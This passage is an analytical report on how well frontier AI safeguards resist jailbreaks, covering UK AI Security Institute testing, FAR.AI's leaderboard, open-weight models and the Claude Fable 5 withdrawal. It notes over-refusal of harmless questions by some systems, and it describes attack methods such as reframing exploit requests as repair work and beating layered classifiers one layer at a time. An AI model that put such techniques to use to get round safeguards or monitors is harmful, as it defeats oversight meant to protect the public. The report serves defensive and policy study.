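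Attacks have also become more time-consuming. In 2023 an amateur could copy a working ChatGPT jailbreak in minutes, while the winners of the 2025 challenge needed dozens of hours. It is less certain that the time required kept rising after that. The only high-risk flaw in the final version took 30 hours to find, longer than the quickest discovery on any earlier version. But the quickest of 13 discoveries would usually be faster than a single discovery, even if the systems were equally secure.

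It is hard to say how much of this progress came from red-team findings and how much from extra spending. Attack success fell from 86% to 4.4% mainly because Anthropic decided to build and run separate classifiers. Known jailbreaks helped with the training data, but Sharma and colleagues also found that larger classifiers, more data and more ways of rewriting the examples generally improved security. A company can pay for all of these without receiving any new jailbreak reports. The summary of *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies (2025) of the UK AI Security Institute, similarly attributes safety gains to investment in engineering rather than to more intelligent models.

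Red-teaming contributed more to the exchange classifier, because attacks revealed the blind spot it was meant to remove. Cunningham and colleagues let the existing type of input classifier read the answers too, which required no new training method. The rate of high-risk flaws fell by about half, but some of the improvement may have come from using a larger model to read the answers than the old output classifier. Testing the old structure with an equally large output classifier would have separated the two effects.

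The later versions were much cheaper to run, so higher running costs cannot explain why they remained at least as secure. Anthropic did spend more on research, and it built the larger classifiers in these versions from a newer Claude model.

Peng and colleagues' experiment comes closest to separating the two contributions. Retraining on the reported examples alone left a 12% success rate, and using computing power to generate imitations reduced it to 1.3%. But someone had to find the original jailbreaks before they could be imitated. Other developers could make the same kind of repair if they knew about the attacks, but because Anthropic's bounties have confidentiality terms, those developers may have to wait until Anthropic publishes a description. Anthropic described the blind spot in its separate classifiers in January 2026, after building a replacement.

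## Repeated testing by the UK AI Security Institute

Anthropic's bounties attracted different people each time, so it is hard to tell whether a defence improved or its attackers were less skilled. The UK AI Security Institute allows a more consistent comparison because it employs a team of specialists who attack one model after another, from several developers. It was founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and first published results on safeguards in May 2024. No other expert team has such a long public record of attacking successive models. That record has gaps, since the institute often withholds companies' names and some of its results are public only because a developer chose to describe them.

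### How the testing works

Developers voluntarily let the UK AI Security Institute's team attack their systems, often before release. The team privately reports what it finds, the developer makes repairs, and the team tries again. The institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives two reasons for the work: it helps governments understand the risks of AI and helps developers strengthen their systems.

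OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes one such collaboration, on biological misuse. The work began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the testers its internal rules on biology, unreleased versions of the safeguards, and models with some protections removed. They could also read the chain of thought that OpenAI's safety monitor writes before deciding whether to block something. OpenAI switched off account bans and sometimes disabled individual safeguards so that the testers could study the others separately.

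Anthropic gave government testers similar access, including the scores its classifiers assigned during an attack. A tester who sees these scores knows at once whether a change of wording helped, even if the system still blocks the request. The testers could also develop an attack on an unprotected model, then adapt it to stronger and stronger safeguards.

The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, and the two teams met about once a week. Some weaknesses came from how OpenAI had set up the product, which let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI fixed these through ordinary engineering. Other reports led it to change how it enforced its policies or to train its classifiers further. It also used the institute's universal jailbreaks to measure whether its monitoring had improved.

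According to OpenAI, the institute thought the safeguards had become much stronger by the end. Getting past all of them required sophisticated techniques, and developing an attack set off so many moderation flags that an ordinary user would probably have been banned before finishing. OpenAI gave no times or success rates for the individual rounds, so outsiders cannot tell how much each repair contributed.

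The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found two software flaws in ChatGPT Agent that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. CAISI then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, whereas strengthening the biological safeguards took months of repeated testing.

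### From ten minutes to seven hours

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarised two years of testing. The institute reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested. The jailbroken models answered forbidden questions almost as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

Every system failed, so the institute compared them by how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak that worked reliably. Its main example is two leading systems released six months apart, both tested on biological misuse. The experts broke the earlier one in 10 minutes with a jailbreak that was already public. The later one took them more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and they had to invent a new jailbreak.

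Davies, who works on these tests, gave figures for other comparisons in his 2025 talk. The differences between kinds of harm and between developers were also very large:

| What differed | Less protected | Better protected | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart (biological misuse) | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | 40 |
| Kind of harm (same model) | 10 minutes for other harms | 5 hours for biological misuse | 30 |
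| Developer (recent models) | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |

These differences help explain why people get conflicting impressions of jailbreaks. A company can truthfully report that experts struggled for hours to get dangerous biological information from its new model, while users post other harmful answers from the same model on the day of its release. The institute also found that, within each category of harm, models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

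Biological misuse is easier to guard against partly because dangerous biological information has fewer legitimate uses than information in fields such as security research. Safeguards on open-weight models, which users can remove, had improved much less than those on closed models.

### Investment or intelligence

Davies attributes the progress mainly to the money and effort that companies directed at particular harms. The institute has seen little sign that smarter models recognise what an attacker is doing and refuse to help, as he recalls some people had expected. In its agent contest with Gray Swan, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Greater capability can even help an attacker, who may be able to converse with the model in a language or code that a weaker monitoring system does not understand.

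OpenAI's results for later models support this explanation. GPT-5.5 resisted 12.1% of a fixed set of jailbreaks aimed at severe biological harm, and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 10.3%. OpenAI then introduced new training against jailbreaks, and GPT-6 Luna, the smallest model in the next family, resisted 73.0%. Luna scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on all of OpenAI's main tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so greater capability cannot explain the improvement.

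OpenAI warns that Luna may do well partly because it refuses more requests of every kind. In another test, Luna refused about 4% of harmless biology questions, compared with about 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but this increase is small compared with the gain in resistance. A more serious limitation is that the jailbreaks came from a fixed list rather than from people adapting their attacks to the new model.

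If Davies is right, the gains could disappear when a company stops paying for them, and they won't spread automatically to other harms or companies. Red-teaming helps by showing a company where to spend, but the institute's results do not separate that benefit from the effect of the spending.

### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

In 2026 the institute shifted its published safeguard tests to cyberattacks. Jailbreaks had become more dangerous, since GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. The Decoder reports that the institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step agentic tasks.

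OpenAI responded with several updates to its safeguards. These may have blocked the jailbreak completely, but a configuration problem in the system OpenAI had deployed prevented the institute from taking the crucial last step of testing how well the final version worked.

Six hours is much longer than the 10 minutes that Davies gave for harms outside biology in 2025, which may mean that companies have begun to protect against cyberattack as seriously as against biological misuse. But the comparison is loose, because Davies was describing a different model and a mixture of harms.

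OpenAI strengthened its safeguards again for GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026. It added classifiers that read the model's internal activations, much like Anthropic's probe, and reported that the new safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as before. Safeguards remained stronger for biology than for cyber activity. On a set of difficult examples, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology and 80.6% of the dangerous cyber activity.

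OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) confirms that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch. It often developed them within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. The jailbroken model seemed to keep its full ability on public tests of hacking skill.

OpenAI writes that it "has worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks" that the institute reported, which leaves open whether every jailbreak stopped working. By contrast, it says that it mitigated all the findings of four private red-teaming companies before launch. OpenAI does not mention the institute confirming any of the repairs, and the institute expected more testing to reveal similar jailbreaks.

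OpenAI had also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using more than 700,000 hours of processor time. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a collection of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it completed without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time at first and never after OpenAI's repairs. This is good evidence that OpenAI can repair a particular jailbreak, but little evidence about the different ones that the institute's experts kept finding.

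No comparable public series exists for Google's or Anthropic's newest models. No post title on the UK AI Security Institute's blog up to late October 2026 announces a safeguard test of a Gemini model or of Claude Fable, although the institute expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025. Other teams have tested the newer Claude models in different ways. For example, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used automated attacks to try to get Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 to answer 7,826 harmful requests. Tests like this cannot extend the UK institute's record, which is measured in hours of expert work.

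### What hours of expert work measure

Davies himself calls the time needed to find a jailbreak a "pretty rough metric". The 40-fold figure rests on one pair of systems, and luck can make a large difference to a single search. Suppose two systems are equally hard to break and an expert is equally likely to succeed at any moment. If $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the times the expert needs on each, the probability that the second takes at least $r$ times as long as the first is

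$$P\left(\frac{T_B}{T_A}\ge r\right)=\frac{1}{1+r}.$$

For the observed ratio of 42, this is about 2%. The later system was therefore probably harder to break, but how much harder is very uncertain. On the same assumptions, a 90% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from about 2 to 800. Real searches are probably less random than assumed here, especially when an expert starts from a public jailbreak, so the interval should be narrower.

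The 40-fold increase also depends on which systems the institute compared. The institute presented this pair as an example of significant progress, and it acknowledges that progress can look rapid or very slow depending on the systems and harms compared. It did not say whether the same company made both systems. Recent models from different developers differed about tenfold, so if the pair came from two companies, much of the increase might reflect the choice of company rather than six months of progress.

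Improvement in the testers' skill biases the measure in the other direction. Davies says his team develops more sophisticated attacks each time the defenders make progress. If the team had become twice as fast between the two tests, it would have needed 14 hours for the second system at its earlier speed, and the true improvement would be about 80-fold. For the same reason, the hours spent on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 could hide an improvement in OpenAI's safeguards. Attacking an old system again with the latest methods would help separate changes in the testers' skill from changes in the safeguards, as long as the developer still had a working copy.

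Automation makes expert hours even harder to interpret. According to Anthropic, government testers had built a system by September 2025 that could improve a weak jailbreak until it became an effective universal one. Such tools, which now include Boundary Point Jailbreaking, replace some of the expert's time with computing, which a count of human hours leaves out.

The hours also do not translate directly into what an attack would cost a criminal. At an assumed fee of £150 an hour, seven hours of expert work costs £1,050, which a criminal group could easily afford. Because the jailbreak is universal, using it for a hundred requests would reduce the cost to about £10 each.

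However, most attackers would need far longer than the institute's experts. They cannot read the safety monitor's reasoning or see which classifier blocked them, and their accounts can be banned. If developing a jailbreak triggers 300 moderation flags and the AI company closes an account after ten, the attacker needs 30 accounts. Getting those accounts may be a bigger obstacle than the hours of work, although the software that criminals already use to open accounts in bulk would make it easier.

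An attacker also has to turn the model's answers into a working weapon or cyberattack. The institute warns that a model's willingness to answer may be a poor guide to risk, because it does not show whether the information is correct or whether a beginner could use it.

Even imperfect safeguards can be useful if they delay misuse. The institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", a period in which governments and companies can prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. The buffer may be short, since the institute found in mid-2026 that the best open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released only four to seven months earlier. Once an open-weight model catches up, an attacker can download it and remove its safeguards, however long it would take to jailbreak the closed model.

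### What a repair shows about the next attack

When a developer blocks a reported jailbreak, it has removed one way of getting past the safeguards. How much this delays the next attacker depends on how many other ways remain. If all of them are equally easy to find and a repair closes a fraction $f$ of them, the average time needed to find another rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-f}.$$

Closing one route in a hundred therefore adds about 1% to the time the next attacker needs, while closing nine in ten makes it ten times as long. A 42-fold increase would require closing nearly 98% of the routes. In practice, people tend to find the easiest routes first, so closing those should help more than the formula suggests.

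By the same reasoning, the time the institute needed for each round of testing would be worth publishing. If each round took much longer than the last, the supply of jailbreaks would probably be running out, as Rescorla had hoped to find for software flaws. If every round took about the same time, the repairs would be making little difference to a skilled attacker, unless the testers were also getting faster. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI disclosed only that the institute often needed hours.

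GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, provides the best evidence so far that OpenAI's repairs last. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company re-ran jailbreaks from its earlier testing periods to make sure that its safeguards still covered them. None of the previously reported cyber jailbreaks produced a successful attack on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can write working exploits for known software flaws. OpenAI's systematic variations on established attacks also failed. Astra had the skill to succeed, since it scored 100% on ExploitBench under the more permissive settings meant for approved security professionals.

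Protection against known jailbreaks therefore carried over to a new and much more capable model, and it covered at least the variants that OpenAI tried. But when OpenAI searched for new techniques, it still found more jailbreaks that made Astra help write exploits. OpenAI added protections against them and continued testing those protections with adapted attacks. It did not report how much effort the new jailbreaks took to find, so it is unclear whether Astra is harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6.

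Four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria, which required a jailbreak to get past its policies and preserve the model's abilities. This is encouraging, but the institute's team would have been a harder test, because it found a universal jailbreak in every system covered by its 2025 report and in every round of testing on GPT-5.6. OpenAI's account of Astra's safeguard testing includes no results from the institute. The institute did examine how easily others could monitor Astra's reasoning, but it had limited time.

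## Four developers tested with the same public techniques

The UK AI Security Institute tests one developer's system at a time, and its experts invent new attacks when the old ones fail, so its results do not show whether developers in general block a technique once it is public. FAR.AI, the nonprofit testing organisation that Gleave heads, tested this in July 2026 by trying the same attacks on the leading closed models of four companies. It published the results as the AI Security Leaderboard, which it plans to update as new models come out.

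### How the test worked

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, broke known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks. Most came from research papers, public code and online forums, and FAR.AI devised a few itself. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so the researchers tried a sample of 1,500 combinations. Software picked 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together the other 500. Each combination was a fixed template into which any harmful request could be inserted.

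The requests covered five domains, with 72 requests in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattack. Half stated a harmful purpose openly, and half asked for specialist information that has few innocent uses. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per domain, and dropped it from any domain where it failed on more than half. They tested the remaining combinations on 24 more requests and then on the full set. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of a domain's requests.

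An answer counted as a success only if three automated graders agreed that it complied, addressed what the attacker had asked for, and contained enough of the harmful details on a checklist. People checked 600 answers and found that the graders had passed 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the real successes. Because of those missed successes, some jailbreaks that should have counted as universal probably fell short of 75%. Nobody checked whether the answers were correct.

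| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert (of 500) | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

For Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. For Gemini, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. Random and expert attacks did best in the same domains. The expert did better mostly by leaving out building blocks that rarely help, and did not find a new kind of weakness in either model.

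If the random sample was roughly representative, more than six million of the possible combinations would be universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, too many for SpaceXAI to block one at a time.

A different choice of attacks can produce a different ranking. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, scores models against exploits that researchers have already reported. These attacks worked 36% of the time on OpenAI's older GPT-5.4, 34% on Grok 4.20 and 18% on Gemini 3.5 Flash. 0DIN and FAR.AI tested different models with different attacks, so their rankings do not contradict each other. However, FAR.AI's results apply only to weapons and hacking.

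### What the cost figures mean

The average cost is the amount FAR.AI spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This implies that FAR.AI spent about $3,650 on Grok (63 jailbreaks at $58 each) and about $5,000 on Gemini (18 at $278 each). FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a lower figure of $24 for Grok's cyber domain.

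A real attacker needs only one jailbreak but must be sure it is reliable. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost for an attacker who tries each combination on eight requests, confirms the promising ones on about a hundred, and stops at the first success. This method counts near-identical jailbreaks as partly the same discovery. In the cyber domain, the estimated cost is $206 rather than $24 for Grok and $581 for Gemini, but the order of the models stays the same.

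No average exists for a model with no universal jailbreaks, because it would mean dividing by zero. FAR.AI instead calculated how common such jailbreaks could be without the search finding any. If a share $q$ of all combinations are universal jailbreaks, the probability that 1,000 random ones include none is $(1-q)^{1000}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$(1-q)^{1000}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad q\approx\frac{3}{1000}=0.3\%.$$

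FAR.AI can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of combinations work, so an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average to find one that does. The published bound of $14,200 works out to about $43 per combination tested.

That $43 is probably too high. The bound hardly changes when the attacker first screens combinations on eight requests, although screening cut the estimated cost of a chemical jailbreak for Grok from $719 to $102. The bound therefore appears to be based on running the full test of 103 requests on nearly every combination. An attacker who dropped failing combinations after eight requests would pay about $1,100 for the same search. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would still cost much more to break than Grok, but not a hundred times as much.

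The bound also allows for as many as 300,000 undiscovered jailbreaks, or 0.3% of 100 million combinations. However, all these figures assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software and never loses an account, which could make attacks look easier than they are. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

### Why the same fixes did not reach every model

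FAR.AI rewrote the public jailbreaks before using them because it expected developers to have patched the exact wording of popular ones. "What transfers is the underlying mechanism," Timm and colleagues write. They did not test the original wordings, so the patching is an assumption, though it fits OpenAI's shallow repair of 2023. The claim that mechanisms transfer has good support, because new versions of old ideas worked hundreds of times on Grok and Gemini. These two models therefore fail the second test of durability, which requires a fix to cover variants.

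All four companies could read about both the attacks and the defences. Anthropic has published its classifier designs, and OpenAI has described how it trains models to reason about whether to refuse. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards, which Anthropic deployed in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. Publication evidently did not lead Google or SpaceXAI to protect their models equally well.

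The results for biology suggest that these two companies knew how to build better defenses. Random search found no universal biological jailbreak for either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The graders missed a third of the real successes in biology, which may exaggerate the difference from other domains. Timm and colleagues also took a measurement that did not depend on the graders. They sent every request without a jailbreak and recorded how often the company's system blocked it before the model wrote anything. Google's system blocked at least 97% of the biology requests and none of those about radiological weapons, explosives or cyberattacks. Gemini itself refused nearly all the requests that the system let through, but jailbreaks could get past its refusals.

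In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Gleave gives two explanations. Developers began with biology, and good safeguards take about a year to develop, so small safety teams may never have reached chemistry or explosives. Biology also has a clearer boundary between harmful and harmless questions than chemistry does. International treaties already list the main chemical weapons, so the sensitive information is how to manufacture them, which overlaps with ordinary industrial chemistry.

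Companies also disagree about which reports are urgent. Gleave says that one developer may answer a report of a serious universal jailbreak with "Sorry, that's not on our roadmap", while another gives the same kind of report its highest priority. Neither private reporting nor publication therefore guarantees a repair. FAR.AI sent the companies an unredacted version of its results before the launch, but Timm and colleagues report no replies or repairs.

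An attacker can take advantage of these differences by choosing the weakest model that is good enough for the job. If $C_i$ is the cost of jailbreaking model $i$, and $A$ is the set of models capable of the job, the attacker's cost is

$$\min_{i\in A} C_i.$$

Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards make attackers' work harder only for tasks that less protected models cannot do. When a published technique works on several companies' models, attackers can keep using it until the last of those companies blocks it.

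In response, FAR.AI released a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the leaderboard. Under this standard, no known or easily discovered version of the tested attacks should reliably obtain usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Other developers already use defences that FAR.AI thinks would be sufficient. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to compare safeguards across models. A shared standard would fill that gap. Gleave also suggests that developers privately share the lists of requests they train their models to refuse.

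Developers can prepare for the standard, which is a common weakness of published tests. The huge number of combinations makes memorising them impractical, but a developer could still train its model against the 67 building blocks and leave it vulnerable to other techniques. FAR.AI plans to revise the list.

The leaderboard also gives no credit for answering harmless questions. Anthropic's system blocked all 360 plain harmful requests before Fable 5 could write anything, but when Gleave asked how sake is fermented, the system treated this as a biology question and passed it to an older model. Such broad blocking may not be necessary, because OpenAI's system blocked few of the chemical or explosives requests at that stage, and testers still found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in those domains.

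### From one version to the next

Timm and colleagues also tested earlier models from three of the companies. They found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, so the protection carried over to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Because they found none in the newer models either, the results can't show whether the protection also became stronger.

SpaceXAI's progress was much narrower. The expert's combinations included ten universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more, and random search found more of them overall. Even the improvement in biology may be smaller than it looks, because a jailbreak whose success rate fell from 78% to 70% would no longer be counted but would still be very useful to an attacker.

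A fix can also disappear in a later model. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, a FAR.AI report on its own work, says its findings prompted OpenAI and Google to make fixes in GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of these findings came from a test of whether models would try to persuade people of harmful ideas. When FAR.AI tested newer models in February 2026, OpenAI's almost never complied on extreme topics, but Gemini 3 Pro, the successor to Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed to nearly every request without any jailbreak.

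### Why GPT-5.6 Sol passed this test and failed another

GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 combinations, yet the UK AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its testing before GPT-5.6 was released. The results differ mainly because FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks. It used fixed templates regardless of the model's answers, while the institute's experts could revise attacks that failed. Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive attacks because running a separate search against each model for so many combinations and requests would have cost too much.

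Attackers who adapt do far better against layered safeguards. Suppose a system has three independent layers that each let through one wording in 20. A random wording gets past all three only once in 8,000 tries, so a sample of 1,000 would probably find nothing. An attacker who can tell which layer blocked the request can work on one layer at a time. That takes about 20 tries per layer, or 60 in all, provided that each new wording still gets past the layers already beaten. FAR.AI demonstrated such an attack in 2025. It succeeded on 71% of requests about catastrophic harms, where conventional attacks had never worked.

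The two tests differed in other ways too. FAR.AI used only ordinary chat requests, while some of the institute's jailbreaks let the model carry out long hacking tasks. The institute has also had unusual access to OpenAI's safeguards, which may help explain why it often needed only hours. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that his team takes weeks to find a universal jailbreak in the best-protected models.

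Gleave nevertheless thinks defenders now have the advantage against attackers who want detailed, extended help with a harmful project. He had believed the opposite for most of a decade. These attackers have to keep the model cooperating for thousands of words while other systems check its answers and its reasoning. FAR.AI's testers can usually persuade a model to help, but they find it very hard to stop the model from describing the harmful plan in its reasoning, where a monitor can catch it.

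Developers can also retrain these outside monitors quickly and cheaply once they discover a jailbreak. Gleave compares a good jailbreak to a zero-day, which attackers can use quietly for a while but lose if they use it widely. If this is right, a published jailbreak for Claude or ChatGPT would soon stop working on those models, but it might keep working on models whose developers respond more slowly.

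### Models that nobody can patch

These quick repairs cannot reach an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. FAR.AI left such models off the first leaderboard while it worked out a fair standard for them. Gleave says FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to jailbreak one. Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

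Some of this weakness comes from neglect. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. DeepSeek could not withdraw the older model, but it could have trained the new one to resist a jailbreak that was already public. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of the harmful requests for the leaderboard.

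But refusal training alone would not solve the problem. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, tested the open-weight model that the Beijing company Moonshot released in October. Kimi complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly, and with up to 99.4% when they used the same fixed attack for every request. Anyone with enough computing power can also retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing, although Gleave's team usually needs a few weeks to set this up for a new model.

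A more lasting defence is to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. Moonshot tried something similar with Kimi. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed hacking data before releasing the weights. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026) connects the decision with growing fears of AI-assisted cyberattacks. FAR.AI's results do not show that this failed, because a model can comply with a request for an attack and still carry it out badly. Measuring the benefit would require testing a jailbroken copy on real hacking tasks.

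Restoring knowledge excluded from a model's training is harder than removing its refusals, because an attacker has to collect the excluded material and train the model on it. Every downloaded copy has the same gap, so the protection needs no later patch. Gleave considers this approach promising for biology, where most users would hardly notice the loss. It is less suitable for cybersecurity, because ordinary programmers and defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

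Open-weight models therefore limit how long the safety gains at Anthropic and OpenAI last. For cyberattacks, that may be only the four to seven months that the UK institute estimated. Even after that, an attacker needs either expensive hardware to run the largest open-weight models or a hosting company that does not check what its customers are doing.

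## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks in July 2026, but it had just spent nearly three weeks off the market because of one reported jailbreak. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes this as the first time the US government had used export controls to restrict an AI model.

### From launch to shutdown

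Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 was available to everyone, so its safeguards had to prevent the public from using the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes these safeguards as the strongest the company had ever applied, and says it doubled the number of people working on them in the month before launch.

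*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours red-teaming the model without finding a universal jailbreak. However, CNAS notes that Fable 5's model card describes a jailbreak that the UK institute developed within hours for single questions and extended within days to longer agentic tasks. Anthropic presumably did not count it as universal.

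On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had jailbroken the new model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and, without explaining the threat, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The written order arrived at 5.21 p.m., and users lost access by about 10 p.m.

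The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, a post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, points out that the order also barred the UK AI Security Institute, one of the teams that had been looking for weaknesses in Fable.

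On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

### What Amazon's researchers had found

Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and has advised the US government. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* summarises her description of the report. The researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and a Claude Opus model batches of open-source code with known flaws and asked for a security review. Fable refused at first but cooperated when the researchers presented the job as ordinary repair work. After several more manual steps, they had scripts for testing whether a patch worked.

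Moussouris did not consider this a jailbreak, because defenders need a model to find flaws, fix them and test the fixes. However, the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* quotes her as saying that the scripts could be turned into proof-of-concept attack code in several stages. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic mentioned only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". In its post of 30 June, it added that in one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. That code makes Amazon's concern easier to understand, since Anthropic itself wants Fable to refuse to develop exploits.

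Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws Fable had found. Eight models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had given nobody access to the abilities that make Mythos dangerous.

Anthropic ran those tests itself. The security experts who signed an open letter against the controls, more than a hundred according to Techzine, agreed that other models could do the same work. But Moussouris told Techzine that she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report, so the other signatories must have relied on her description and their own experience with the models.

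There is also a problem with the comparison itself. Amazon's researchers used flaws that were already known and, according to Anthropic, fairly simple. Let $r$ be the share of flaws in a test that someone manages to exploit with a given model. The advantage that the technique gives an attacker is

$$u=r_{\text{Fable}}-\max(r_{\text{Opus 4.8}},\,r_{\text{GPT-5.5}}).$$

If the weaker models succeed on every flaw in the test, $u$ cannot be above zero, even if the technique would help a lot on harder flaws. Mowshowitz therefore proposed a different experiment, using unpatched code in which Mythos found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Someone would attack the code using Fable and the reported technique, without knowing where the flaw is, and others would try with the two weaker models. If Fable did no better, Anthropic would have much stronger evidence for its conclusion.

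### The government's case

Anthropic told officials that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same things. Fortune (2026) reports that the officials still maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly the administration's AI "czar", wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said the government had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. A senior official told Politico, in a remark quoted by IAPP, that the government had pleaded with Anthropic for hours to cooperate and turned to export controls as "a last resort".

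Much of the officials' anger was about Anthropic's attitude. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes one official who thought the company had not taken the request seriously enough, given what it had led the government to expect before the launch. Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Deploying a retrained classifier can take days, so even with a full report, Anthropic could hardly have repaired the model in 90 minutes and could only have withdrawn it.

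A short pause would have been defensible. On Friday morning, officials knew that somebody had got past Fable's safeguards within three days of its release, and that the model behind those safeguards was Mythos. They could not yet know whether the same approach would work on more dangerous requests. The case for a pause weakened as the days passed and the government and Anthropic had time to find out.

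The government may also have asked for something impossible. Myle reports in *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks* that the White House demanded a model with no jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The proof does not address how hard the remaining jailbreaks are to find, and a regulator could reasonably set a standard for that. The government eventually accepted a repair aimed at one technique.

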